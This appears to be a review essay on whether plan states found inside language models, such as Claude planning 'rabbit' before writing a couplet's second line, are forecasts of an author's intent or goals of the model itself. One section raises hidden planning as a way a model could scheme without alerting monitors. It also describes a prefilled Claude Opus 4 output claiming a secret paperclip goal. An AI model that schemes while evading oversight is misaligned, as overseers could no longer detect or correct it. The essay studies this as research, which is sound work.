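# Plans inside language models: predictions of what an author intends, or goals of the system's own

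## Predicting a writer's plan and having a plan

Large language models write text one word or piece of a word at a time, but some represent a word internally well before they write it, and that representation affects the words in between. The best-known example is a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the computation behind the last word and found a representation of "rabbit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

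A plan state is an internal state that represents something to come later in the text and affects what the model writes before getting there. The term is neutral among three readings. On the forecast reading, a plan state is a prediction of what the text's author intends to write. On the goal reading, it functions as a goal of the system that has it. On the dual reading, it is both.

A reader who covers the second line and guesses that it will end in "rabbit" has made a forecast. The poet who has chosen "rabbit" and is looking for a line to end with it has a goal. The closest human parallel to the dual reading is a poet who expects to write "rabbit" because she has chosen it, provided that the choice and the expectation are a single state. Philosophers call the difference between the reader and the poet a difference in direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, whereas someone with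 a goal tries to make the world match it. Ward (2026) draws a related distinction between descriptive content, which concerns what the world is like, and directive states, which shape what a system does.

In the forecast reading, the "author" need not exist. Nobody else was writing a second line when Claude wrote its own, so a forecast could only be about an implied author, the writer the text suggests.

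Researchers describe planning in language models both as pursuing a goal and as making a prediction, but their choice of words doesn't settle which it is. Lindsey and colleagues write of the model working backwards from "goal states", and Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also call the planned word the model's goal. *What's the plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming and question answering across many models, describes the same sort of behaviour as preparation for "a predicted future token".

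### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$. This is next-token prediction, and by itself it produces no text. To get text, a program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Usually the program picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, but for the couplet the researchers took the most likely token at every step. Either way, the model's predictions become part of the text it predicts from next, unlike the guesses of someone reading a printed poem.

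Between input and output, the model encodes the text in long lists of numbers, its activations. Particular directions or units in these activations, called features, stand for recognisable concepts. In a technique called steering, researchers add or remove a feature while the model is running and check whether the output changes. When the Anthropic team subtracted the feature for "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added the feature for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

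Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of existing documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers train it further on dialogues, using examples or rewards, until it responds the way they prefer. The character whose turns the model writes in those dialogues is the Assistant. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a post-trained model, but there is some evidence that post-training did not create its habit of planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* (2025), instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, refined planning that the base model already had. However, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a post-trained model with its base model and finds that post-training makes the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy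 or a safety concern, appear inside the model while it is still reading the user's message.

### Why predicting text requires modelling writers

A system that only predicts text may still need to account for people's intentions, as a story fragment in Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), *The Persona Selection Model*, suggests. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, but does not know that he has been quietly seeking the same job for months. A base model completed the passage, in which David protects his own ambitions by giving a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation depends on what David wants and what Linda does not know. It also depends on the story's implicit author, who presumably set up the conflict for a purpose.

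Looking ahead also helps on a much smaller scale. In an online discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gave the example of answering "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer". To predict "An" rather than "A", the model has to work out what comes next.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, set out the general argument with a simple account of where text comes from. An agent has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$. From these it forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention gives rise to an utterance $U$:

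$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

The training data contain only the utterances. The hidden variables, however, explain why the sentences of one document hang together when documents by different people contradict each other, so a model that predicts utterances well has a use for them. The ordinary rules of probability make the connection explicit:

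$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_I p(\text{next token} \mid I, \text{text so far}) \; p(I \mid \text{text so far})$$

The last factor is a distribution over what the author might intend, given the text so far. A real network need not compute this sum, though a perfect predictor's output would have to agree with it. For the couplet, $I$ includes the intended last word of the line. A state that puts most of the weight on "rabbit" is what the forecast reading describes.

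Andreas tested the idea on a small scale, using an imaginary encyclopedia written by three equally large groups of authors. Members of group A believe one set of propositions, members of group B believe a different set, and the remaining authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long, without any information about who had written them. By the fifth token of an article, a linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for group A's articles, it produced group A's propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned to distinguish the types of author because doing so made the next proposition easier to predict.

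### Andreas's two claims

Andreas made two claims based on this experiment and a survey of work on larger models. First, while predicting the next word, language models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. Second, these representations causally affect the model's predictions, so they have the same relation to the generated text as an agent's own states have to what it communicates.

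A 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, which Andreas discusses at length, bears on both. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit tracked whether a review was favourable, and on film reviews it predicted the verdict with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. So the network had inferred one thing a reviewer intends, to praise or to complain, and the inference controlled what it wrote.

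This is good evidence for the causal part of the second claim, but it doesn't justify the inference that follows "and so". Suppose the reader covering the second line has to write it out by guessing one word at a time, and every guess stays on the page. A reader who strongly expects the line to end in "rabbit" will write "starving" on the way there. If somebody could change the expected word to "green", the line would come out differently. The guess affects the writing much as the poet's choice would, yet the reader is only trying to guess right and has no wish for the line to end in "rabbit". Steering experiments therefore show that a plan state affects the text, which the forecast reading and the goal reading both predict.

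Whether the relation is the same in any richer sense depends on what else an agent's intentions do. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a tradition, associated with the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which forming an intention commits an agent to certain conditions, actions and outcomes. It adds Paul Grice's stricter requirement that a speaker with a communicative intention must intend to change an audience's mind by getting the audience to recognise that intention. The paper concludes that chatbots have no communicative intentions. If so, Andreas's second claim is false if "the same relation" means everything that holds between a speaker's intention and the speaker's words. The conclusion would not by itself rule out the goal reading, since a system could aim to end a line on "rabbit" without aiming for anyone to recognise anything. Beckmann and Butlin's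 *Where is the Mind?* (2026), however, cites recent arguments that language models can form something like desires and intentions.

Andreas's remarks support both readings. Andreas writes that the toy network as a whole is clearly not an agent with communicative intent, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. But where language models do simulate goal-directed behaviour, Andreas grants them beliefs and goals in the same sense as a robot's motion planner, whose goal directs what the robot does. Andreas also notes that in the simple account of authorship, a person's intention comes before the utterance, whereas a language model starts with no commitment to any particular beliefs. Evidence about the author then arrives token by token, and some of it comes from chance in sampling.

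The simulator view makes room for both halves of this picture by separating the network from the characters it writes. Its first full statement was *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. On this view, the network resembles the laws of physics in that it determines how a scene unfolds without favoring any outcome. Characters in the text have goals and act on them, while the network only predicts. It does not "want" what its characters want, since it would as readily write a character with the opposite goal, or frustrate a character for the sake of the story. Behind the characters the essay places a "virtual author" with separate intentions. This gives a version of the forecast reading of the couplet in which the virtual author has the goal of reaching "rabbit" and the network makes a prediction about that goal. Beckmann and Butlin describe a newer variant that gives more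 weight to one character, the Assistant. Post-training shapes this character, and by default the model works by predicting what the Assistant would do.

### What turns on the answer

The two readings explain the same line differently. If the plan state is a forecast, the model wrote "starving" because a poet who intends to end the line with "rabbit" is likely to use that word. If it is a goal, the model wrote "starving" because the word helps it end the line with "rabbit". The difference may matter little for a couplet, but it matters more when a model could be planning something with higher stakes. Hanna and Ameisen point out that planning which never appears in the output could let a model scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor it.

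Marks and colleagues describe an example from Claude Opus 4. Someone asked the model what made it different from other AI assistants and used a prefill, which is text placed in the model's turn as if the model had written it. In the prefill, the Assistant reasoned that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded any such goal. Paperclips are the stock example of a runaway machine's goal, so the model more likely predicted what a machine with a secret goal would say. Someone who read the passage as a report of the model's own goal would expect the model to pursue paperclips elsewhere, given the chance, and would probably be wrong.

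The same question arises for every goal that the Assistant appears to have. Marks and colleagues describe a range of answers. At one end, the network is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and only the Assistant has agency. At the other end, the network is like a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. The operating-system view, unlike the shoggoth view, implies that knowing the Assistant's character is enough to predict what the system will do, and that giving that character safe intentions is enough to make the system safe.

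*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that attributing beliefs and intentions to a system is useful because it predicts what the system would do in circumstances that have not come up. The two readings of a plan predict different behavior when the text is changed. Suppose the model has "rabbit" in place at the line break, and an experimenter then begins the second line with "Stealing food was a nasty". If the model is predicting what an author intends, these words are evidence that the author evidently had "habit" in mind, and "rabbit" should simply fade. If "rabbit" is the system's own goal, the system has some reason to work its way back to it, or at least to register that the text has gone wrong. But a plan state that vanishes after the change could still have been a weakly held goal, since poets also give up rhymes when a better one turns up, and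 a language model's apparent beliefs shift easily with context.

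## Plan states that researchers have found in language models

Most later work on planning in language models starts from the carrot couplet experiment. It used one model, whose weights Anthropic keeps private, so other researchers have looked for plan states in open models. They have found some, but fewer than the experiment might suggest, and they disagree about what counts as finding one.

### The couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

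Anthropic says its team expected two sets of features to produce "rabbit" together at the end of the line, without a plan. One set would favour words that rhyme with "grab it", and the other would favour words that make sense after a mention of a carrot.

To check this, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce part of Claude's computation using features, only a few of which are active at any one time. They then calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered the others, to map the route from the prompt to a chosen output word. In the map for "rabbit", the word "it" at the end of the first line activated features for the sound of the rhyme. Those activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline token, which stands for the line break. The candidate features then helped activate features at the end of the second line that make the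 model write "rabbit".

The second network only approximates the model, so the team tested the map by changing features in Claude itself. They suppressed the features for both candidates and added a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. They tried this at one token after another, and the probability of the last word changed only when they intervened at the newline token.

The candidate words also affected the middle of the line. In the map for "like", the "rabbit" features supported features that respond just before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" also removed the comparison, and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit".

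The team then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line on that word 70% of the time. It usually built a suitable line around the word. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, Claude would normally have written about a peaceful night. With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote about the light on a lone white rabbit's path. In a poem about rain, adding "rabbit" produced a "timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the spelling.

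The 70% figure measures how often the model followed a plan that the researchers had put there, not how often Claude plans without their intervention. The team found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the second network had no feature for the planned word.

### Why decoding a future word does not show planning

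An easier way to look for plans is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the text, such as a word the model will write later. In several earlier studies, researchers took successful predictions as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could predict the future output of a model that always writes the same token or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and neither task needs a plan. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

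They instead require a representation that does two things. Suppose the input is $n$ tokens long and $t$ is the planned word or concept.

- In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$.
- In backward planning, the representation causes the model to write a context that licenses $t$, which means words that prepare for it.

The requirement that $k>1$ excludes a state that influences only the next token. The backward condition is harder to meet. When a model reaches "Texas" in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model doesn't need the capital to predict "is" and would have written that word anyway.

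Hanna and Ameisen also repeated one of the probing experiments that they criticise. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe could often predict which animal would appear from the activations on the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in almost every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations on that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan, the animal should have changed to match. This happened in under 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the original animal still appeared.

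The sentences gave little sign of preparation either. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but that description fits many animals. The model could still have stored its choice on earlier tokens, which the researchers did not change in the swap. Even so, the place where the probe found a prediction of the animal had little effect on which animal the model named.

*Before the Choice* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. A probe may find a signal about the future in a model because the model has worked out what would follow from its options. But the model may merely have encoded facts about the situation from which the future follows, or the probe may have learned to work out the future itself. More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

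### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

The clearest evidence that open models meet both conditions comes from a task that involves planning only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant", much like the question about the astronomer. They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an", and tested the Qwen 3 family from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

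All of the models were right on more than 80% of the cases that called for "a", but "a" is the more common article, so it is the safer guess. The models differed on the cases that called for "an". The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion did progressively better, and only the model with 14 billion chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

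Failing to find the answer does not fully explain the smaller models' errors. In a companion task, the prompt said how many animals there had been and how many had left, and the model had to write "is" or "are" before the number remaining. Small models got the number right but still wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

Inside the largest of the five models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" active on "is", two tokens before the model wrote "accountant". These fed into features that promote the articles "a" and "an", which made the model write "an". To test such features across the whole dataset, they selected features that were active on the last word of the prompt and that either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of the ten texts that activated them most strongly.

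They then set a model's planning features to zero in cases where it had given the right article, and it did worse. In cases where it had given the wrong article, they multiplied the features by five, and it did much better. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The decline and the improvement both appeared almost entirely in cases that called for "an", so a plan seems to matter most when the model has to depart from its usual choice.

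The boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models had some of the necessary machinery even though they often failed. Far fewer planning features were active when they failed than when they succeeded.

Hanna and Ameisen found that the "accountant" feature promotes "an" mostly through other features, rather than directly because the two words often occur together. When they froze all the other features and changed only the planning features, the effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features hurt as often as it helped. No planning would be involved if the model treated "an accountant" as one long word. They argue that "is 1 dog left" is much less likely to be treated as a single word, and the models that chose "is" correctly used planning features there too.

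The ability did not carry over to every language. When the models chose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", they had few planning features, and changing those features did little. Results were better in Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, similar to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a set of ten Chinese sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another. In the best case, the model then produced the other sentence's measure word about half the time.

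### Rhymes that arrive late

The same models did less well at writing rhyming lines, which need a much longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. The model with 14 billion parameters rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel, like "craze" and "page", count as rhymes.

It mostly managed this without preparing for the rhyme, and it showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond when a line of verse is about to finish became active. They caused the model to retrieve the sounds needed for the rhyme, which it had stored at the end of the first line, and those sounds then guided the choice of the last word. In one example the first line was "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the model retrieved the sound of "stayed"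 shortly before it wrote "laid".

Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line and boosted those for a different couplet's rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line on the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which counts as forward planning. The middle of the second line also changed, by more than random sampling would explain.

But those changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the changed line, then had the model complete each one with the added features still active. It produced the new rhyme equally often for both. When they removed the added features, the model completed the changed line with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They conclude that the models show no strong backward planning in couplets.

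Researchers did find some planning a few words ahead. Occasionally a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote a phrase ending in that word, such as "in the night". When they boosted such a feature in the middle of a children's story, the model might write that a girl saw "a cat in the night". Larger models did this more often, but even in the largest, only about 10% of the altered texts contained the target word, made sense and led up to that word.

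Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The model completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but they found no plan behind it, because no feature met both conditions of their test. The first condition is that the feature promotes a token that comes later in the text. The second is that suppressing the feature early on changes the next token, changes at least one of the tokens in between and removes the later token from the output. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last moment, when cues from the sound of "grab it" and from the compulsion in "had to" combined. The Anthropic team had expected to see roughly this in Claude.

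The same small model did sometimes plan when it wrote computer code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming problems that the model could solve and were able to classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. After naming the list, the model has to write a comma before it can specify what to sort by. A feature for the "1" that identifies the second item was already active at that point. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket where the comma should have been, and the program failed its test.

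The researchers could not find a rule for when the model planned and when it improvised. In some other cases, suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense. This is weak evidence of planning, because breaking a model also removes the word it was going to write. The researchers also warn that some features passed both parts of the test even though only one of the ten tokens each feature promoted most was related to the rest of the program.

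### Where the rhyme is stored

Jim Maar and three co-authors reach a more favourable verdict in *What's the plan?*, which covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They define backward planning more loosely, as any use of a planning representation in producing the words before the planned one. They count it as successful if those words also make the planned word more likely. They also look for plans less specific than a single word, since a model may have settled on a rhyme in "-ight" without having chosen between "night" and "light".

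For each of ten rhyme families they collected 105 first lines. They averaged a model's activations at the end of the lines in one family, did the same for a second family, and used the difference to steer:

$$s_{1\to 2} = 1.5\,\bigl(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the two averages, and the factor of 1.5 makes the effect more consistent. The researchers added $s_{1\to 2}$ to the activations on a single token while the model read a line from the first family. Most models then rhymed with the second family about as often as they normally produced a correct rhyme.

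To test whether the earlier words in the second line helped lead to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the remaining fragment, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model still supplies "trick" without the first line, the fragment itself must have led to that word. In all the models, the original rhyme family came back more often than chance. With steered lines, the new rhyme family came back at about the same rate.

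This test measures something different from Hanna and Ameisen's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in view and kept the steering on, so the model could find the rhyme at the last moment whatever words came before it, and this could hide a small amount of preparation. Deleting the first line makes such preparation visible, but it could also make a shared topic look like a plan. A couplet whose first line ends in "night" may well continue with stars or darkness, and a line about stars may end in "bright" without any planning. Steering only partly removes this problem, because an average over dozens of lines that end in "-ight" could carry some of their subject matter.

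Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern when models answered questions. They wrote questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", then steered the models' activations at the question mark. This changed both the noun and the article before it in all 23 models.

The strength of the evidence also depends on where steering works. In the rhyming task, every model responded when Maar and colleagues steered on the last word of the first line, but only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly on the newline token, where Claude's candidate rhymes appeared. Steering on the last word is weaker evidence of a plan. Making the model treat "pain" as though it were "sick" is much like editing the prompt, and a different prompt will lead to a different rhyme whether or not the model plans. The newline token has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there has been added by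 the model.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a probe can read at the line break with what the model uses. They tested fourteen models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In many of them, a probe could predict the rhyming word from the newline token, and the signal grew stronger as the models got larger. They then took a model that was continuing from a line ending in "fright", for example, replaced its activations with those from the same line ending in "fear", and counted how often it switched to a rhyme for "fear". They tested replacements at the rhyme word and at the line break separately, with five pairs of lines and 20 completions of each.

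| Model | Switched after a swap at the rhyme word | Switched after a swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the information at the line break. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, the influence moved from the rhyme word to the newline token. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Replacing what these five heads carried from the rhyme word to the newline token had about 90% of the effect of replacing everything on the newline token in the best single layer. The other models continued to depend on the rhyme word. Their newline tokens also contained information about the rhyme, perhaps only because attention had copied it there, but the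 models didn't use it to write the second line.

Size alone does not explain the difference. Llama 3 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B but did not use the line break, while steering at the line break affected the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui leave open whether the architecture or the training is responsible.

Attempts to repeat the Claude experiment on small open models support the same conclusion. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, suppressed one rhyme and added another at each position in the prompt in turn, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, the chance of the new word "around" stayed close to zero at every position except the last, immediately before the rhyming word, where it rose to 46%. The effect is sharp, as it was in Claude, but by Hanna and Ameisen's definition it is not planning, because the state influences only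 the next word. In a corrected version, Jacopin adds that the line break has no causal effect in these two models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also reports that, in the open models it tests, changing features at the newline token never affected the rhyme, and that the token had no unusual concentration of features for upcoming rhymes.

### Plans for moves in a grid

A plan can also be about what to do. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid with walls. The model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and then moved one square at a time towards a marked goal.

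The researchers trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted all ten at once, because a decoder that could use its own earlier guesses might have filled in the rest of a route by itself. It got the first move right 66% of the time from activations at the end of the reasoning, compared with 42% from activations before the reasoning began. For longer stretches, it did better with the earlier activations, from which it got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing among four directions would succeed about 0.1% of the time. Apparently, the activations represented a rough route at the start and later represented mainly the next step.

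Random guessing is a low standard, because routes often repeat the same move and a decoder given only the general direction of the goal would also beat it. The decoder might also have computed the route from the rough map of the grid that Arghal and colleagues found in the same activations. To check for this, they tried decoders of different sizes. If the decoder were solving the maze, one would expect the largest to do best consistently, but it did not.

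The evidence that these activations control the moves is weak. Arghal and colleagues took activations from grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal, and inserted them into the original run. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, and only on the tokens for the grid or on the token just before the move. The moves did not change when they replaced single layers on the kind of tokens from which they had decoded the map and the early plan. They leave the causal question open, so by Hanna and Ameisen's standard they have found a decodable route but not yet a plan.

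When the researchers added a key that opened nothing to the grid, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A system might move towards the key for that reason either because it predicts what a player would do or because it has acquired a goal of its own to collect keys.

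### Ordinary word features

In these experiments, decoding and feature maps show what an internal state represents, and interventions show how the text changes when somebody changes that state. The best cases, such as "rabbit" in Claude and "accountant" in Qwen, have both kinds of evidence. Neither kind settles whether the state is a forecast or a goal. As the example of the guessing reader showed, a forecast can also affect the text.

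Hanna and Ameisen found no special kind of feature for words that a model means to write, which would have helped to distinguish goals from predictions. The planning features they found seem simply to represent the planned word, and are also active when the model isn't planning. A model that plans to write "rabbit" uses much the same features as when it reads about a rabbit. The "green" feature in Claude responds to the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. In the Spanish task, the features for the planned noun responded to the *English* word, which has no grammatical gender and so does not decide between "el" and "la".

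Some features do have a more specific role, like those at the end of Claude's line that make it write "rabbit". Researchers label them "say 'rabbit'", which sounds like an instruction, but "'rabbit' comes next" would describe them equally well, because the model's output is a probability for each possible next token.

The effect of a word feature also depends on the rest of the network. In Hanna and Ameisen's "a" and "an" task, the planning feature for "accountant" helped produce "an accountant". When they boosted the planning features from this task in the middle of children's stories, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it.

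## How a prediction about the ending shapes the words before it

A model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming seems to be choosing a means to an end. But a system that only forecasts would write "an" too. Let $w$ be the word that a sentence is heading for. By the rules of probability,

$$p(\text{next word} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{text}) \times p(\text{next word} \mid \text{text}, w)$$

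The first factor is a forecast of the planned word. The second is the chance of each next word if the planned word is $w$. This sum is the earlier one over an author's intentions, except that each intention is now a single word.

Take "Someone who handles financial records is". Suppose that a model's forecast is 0.6 for "accountant", 0.1 for "auditor" and 0.3 for "bookkeeper", and that the article comes directly before the noun. Then

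$$p(\text{an}) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$$

$$p(\text{a}) = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$$

The predicted noun affects the article before either word is written, but the sum contains no preference for one noun over another. If a network stores this prediction as an internal state and computes the article from it, that state causes both the article and, later, the noun. It therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, which are all that backward planning requires.

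On the forecast reading, the same sum shows how steering changes the article. If a researcher removes "accountant" from the forecast, the other two nouns share all the probability, 0.25 for "auditor" and 0.75 for "bookkeeper", so "an" falls from 0.7 to 0.25 and the model will usually write "a". If the researcher instead raises "accountant" to 0.9 and shrinks the others in proportion, "an" rises to 0.925. On the goal reading, the article changes because the researcher has removed or strengthened the aim that made "an" useful. Both readings predict the changes that Hanna and Ameisen saw when they switched planning features off or boosted them.

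A forecast can also explain why those changes came almost only where the right article was "an", since a model without a forecast can default to "a". Hanna and Ameisen also estimated what share of the prompt's total influence on the output passed through the planning features. The share was larger when the model correctly wrote "an", but never large. They think much of the rest passes through features that detect when an article is due and make both "a" and "an" more likely. This effect is part of the formula's second factor and is the same whichever noun is coming.

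In a real network, a feature for "accountant" that activates a feature for "an" acts like one term in the sum. The model can learn the second factor from existing text, without any preference about how a sentence ends.

A forecast of the ending and a settled aim would sometimes lead to different words. If the probabilities were 0.4 for "bookkeeper", 0.35 for "accountant" and 0.25 for "auditor", a writer who had settled on "bookkeeper", the most likely noun, would write "a" before it. A forecaster would favour "an", because the two nouns that take it have a combined probability of 0.6. If a model chose the article with the higher total probability in such cases, that would count against a single settled aim. It would not rule out several weak, competing aims, because their effects could add up in much the same way.

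### When the prediction becomes part of the text

So far the model has only produced probabilities. Now let a program sample from them. With the original numbers, it picks "an" seven times in ten. Once "an" is in the text, "bookkeeper" is out, and the forecast for "accountant" rises:

$$p(\text{accountant} \mid \text{text}, \text{an}) = \frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.86$$

The model's first prediction of the noun made "an" likely, and "an" then strengthened that prediction. If the model had picked "a", the prediction would have changed to "bookkeeper".

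Over many runs, the system writes "accountant" in $0.7 \times 0.86$, or 60%, of them, which matches the original forecast. Any other forecast would have matched too. If a researcher had steered the probability of "accountant" to 0.9 and kept the steering on, 90% of the runs would have ended in "accountant". A weather forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance can be badly calibrated because the forecast doesn't determine the weather, whereas the ending of the model's sentence depends only on the model's predictions and random sampling.

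If the program always picks the most likely token, as it did for the carrot couplet, the 60% forecast becomes a certainty. But the most likely noun may still not appear. In the example with "bookkeeper" at 0.4, the program would pick "an" and then "accountant".

Some philosophers hold that an intention is a belief that makes itself true, which would fit the dual reading. But a prediction can make itself true without being anyone's aim. If enough people believe a forecast that a bank will fail, they can cause the failure by withdrawing their money, even if the forecaster has savings there and wants the bank to survive.

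The step from 0.6 to 0.86 is odd because the model treats a word it has just produced as if it were new information. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

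As a spectator, the model does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. When the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts the prize. Then the model gets to play. It picks a box by sampling from its prediction of the expert, which amounts to tossing a coin, and then it updates on the choice as if the expert had made it. Whichever box it picks, it is now certain of the prize, although its real chance is one half. If $\theta$ is the position of the prize and $a$ is the box chosen,

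$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\theta = a \mid \text{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The term $\text{do}(a)$ means that something other than the expert's knowledge fixed the choice, so the choice carries no information about where the prize already was. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system can learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the actions themselves.

They add, however, that if opening a box somehow caused the prize to be in it, the model would be right to be certain, because its choice would determine where the prize was.

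Language models meet both situations. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that samples the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then takes it as evidence about a menu printed long before. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives a similar case, in which a language model writes that Maxwell is the author and then receives that claim as input. In these cases the model mistakenly treats its own words as evidence about something they can't change.

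At the end of a sentence, the jump to 0.86 is correct as a prediction of the text, because "an" changes what the system will write next. It would be a mistake as a conclusion about somebody's earlier intention, because no author had a noun in mind before "an".

Andreas gives an example of the same thing happening to a belief, in which the text defines its implied author as it goes along. Suppose a model is completing "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and happens to sample "sentient". Nobody believed this before the model sampled the word, but afterwards the model can only predict the text well by modelling an author who believes it.

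### Reading a text that is already finished

The same network can also read a poem by somebody else. At each token it calculates probabilities for the next one, as it does when it writes, but the program ignores them and supplies the poet's next word. If the network predicts "rabbit" and the poet wrote "habit", the prediction is wrong and cannot change the poet's words.

In a standard language model, the activations at a token depend only on the network and the text up to that point. So if the text up to a line break is the same, the plan state there is the same, whether the program running the model is about to sample a second line or already has one from a book.

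Both cases are easy to describe on the forecast reading. The network makes the same forecast in each, and the program uses it when generating text and discards it when the network is only reading. Defenders of the goal reading have two options. They can accept that the network also has the goal of reaching "rabbit" while it reads, and that the poet blocks this goal by writing "habit". Or they can say that the state is a goal only when a program is turning the network's predictions into text. The goal then belongs to the network and the program together, and nobody could find it by examining the network's activations alone.

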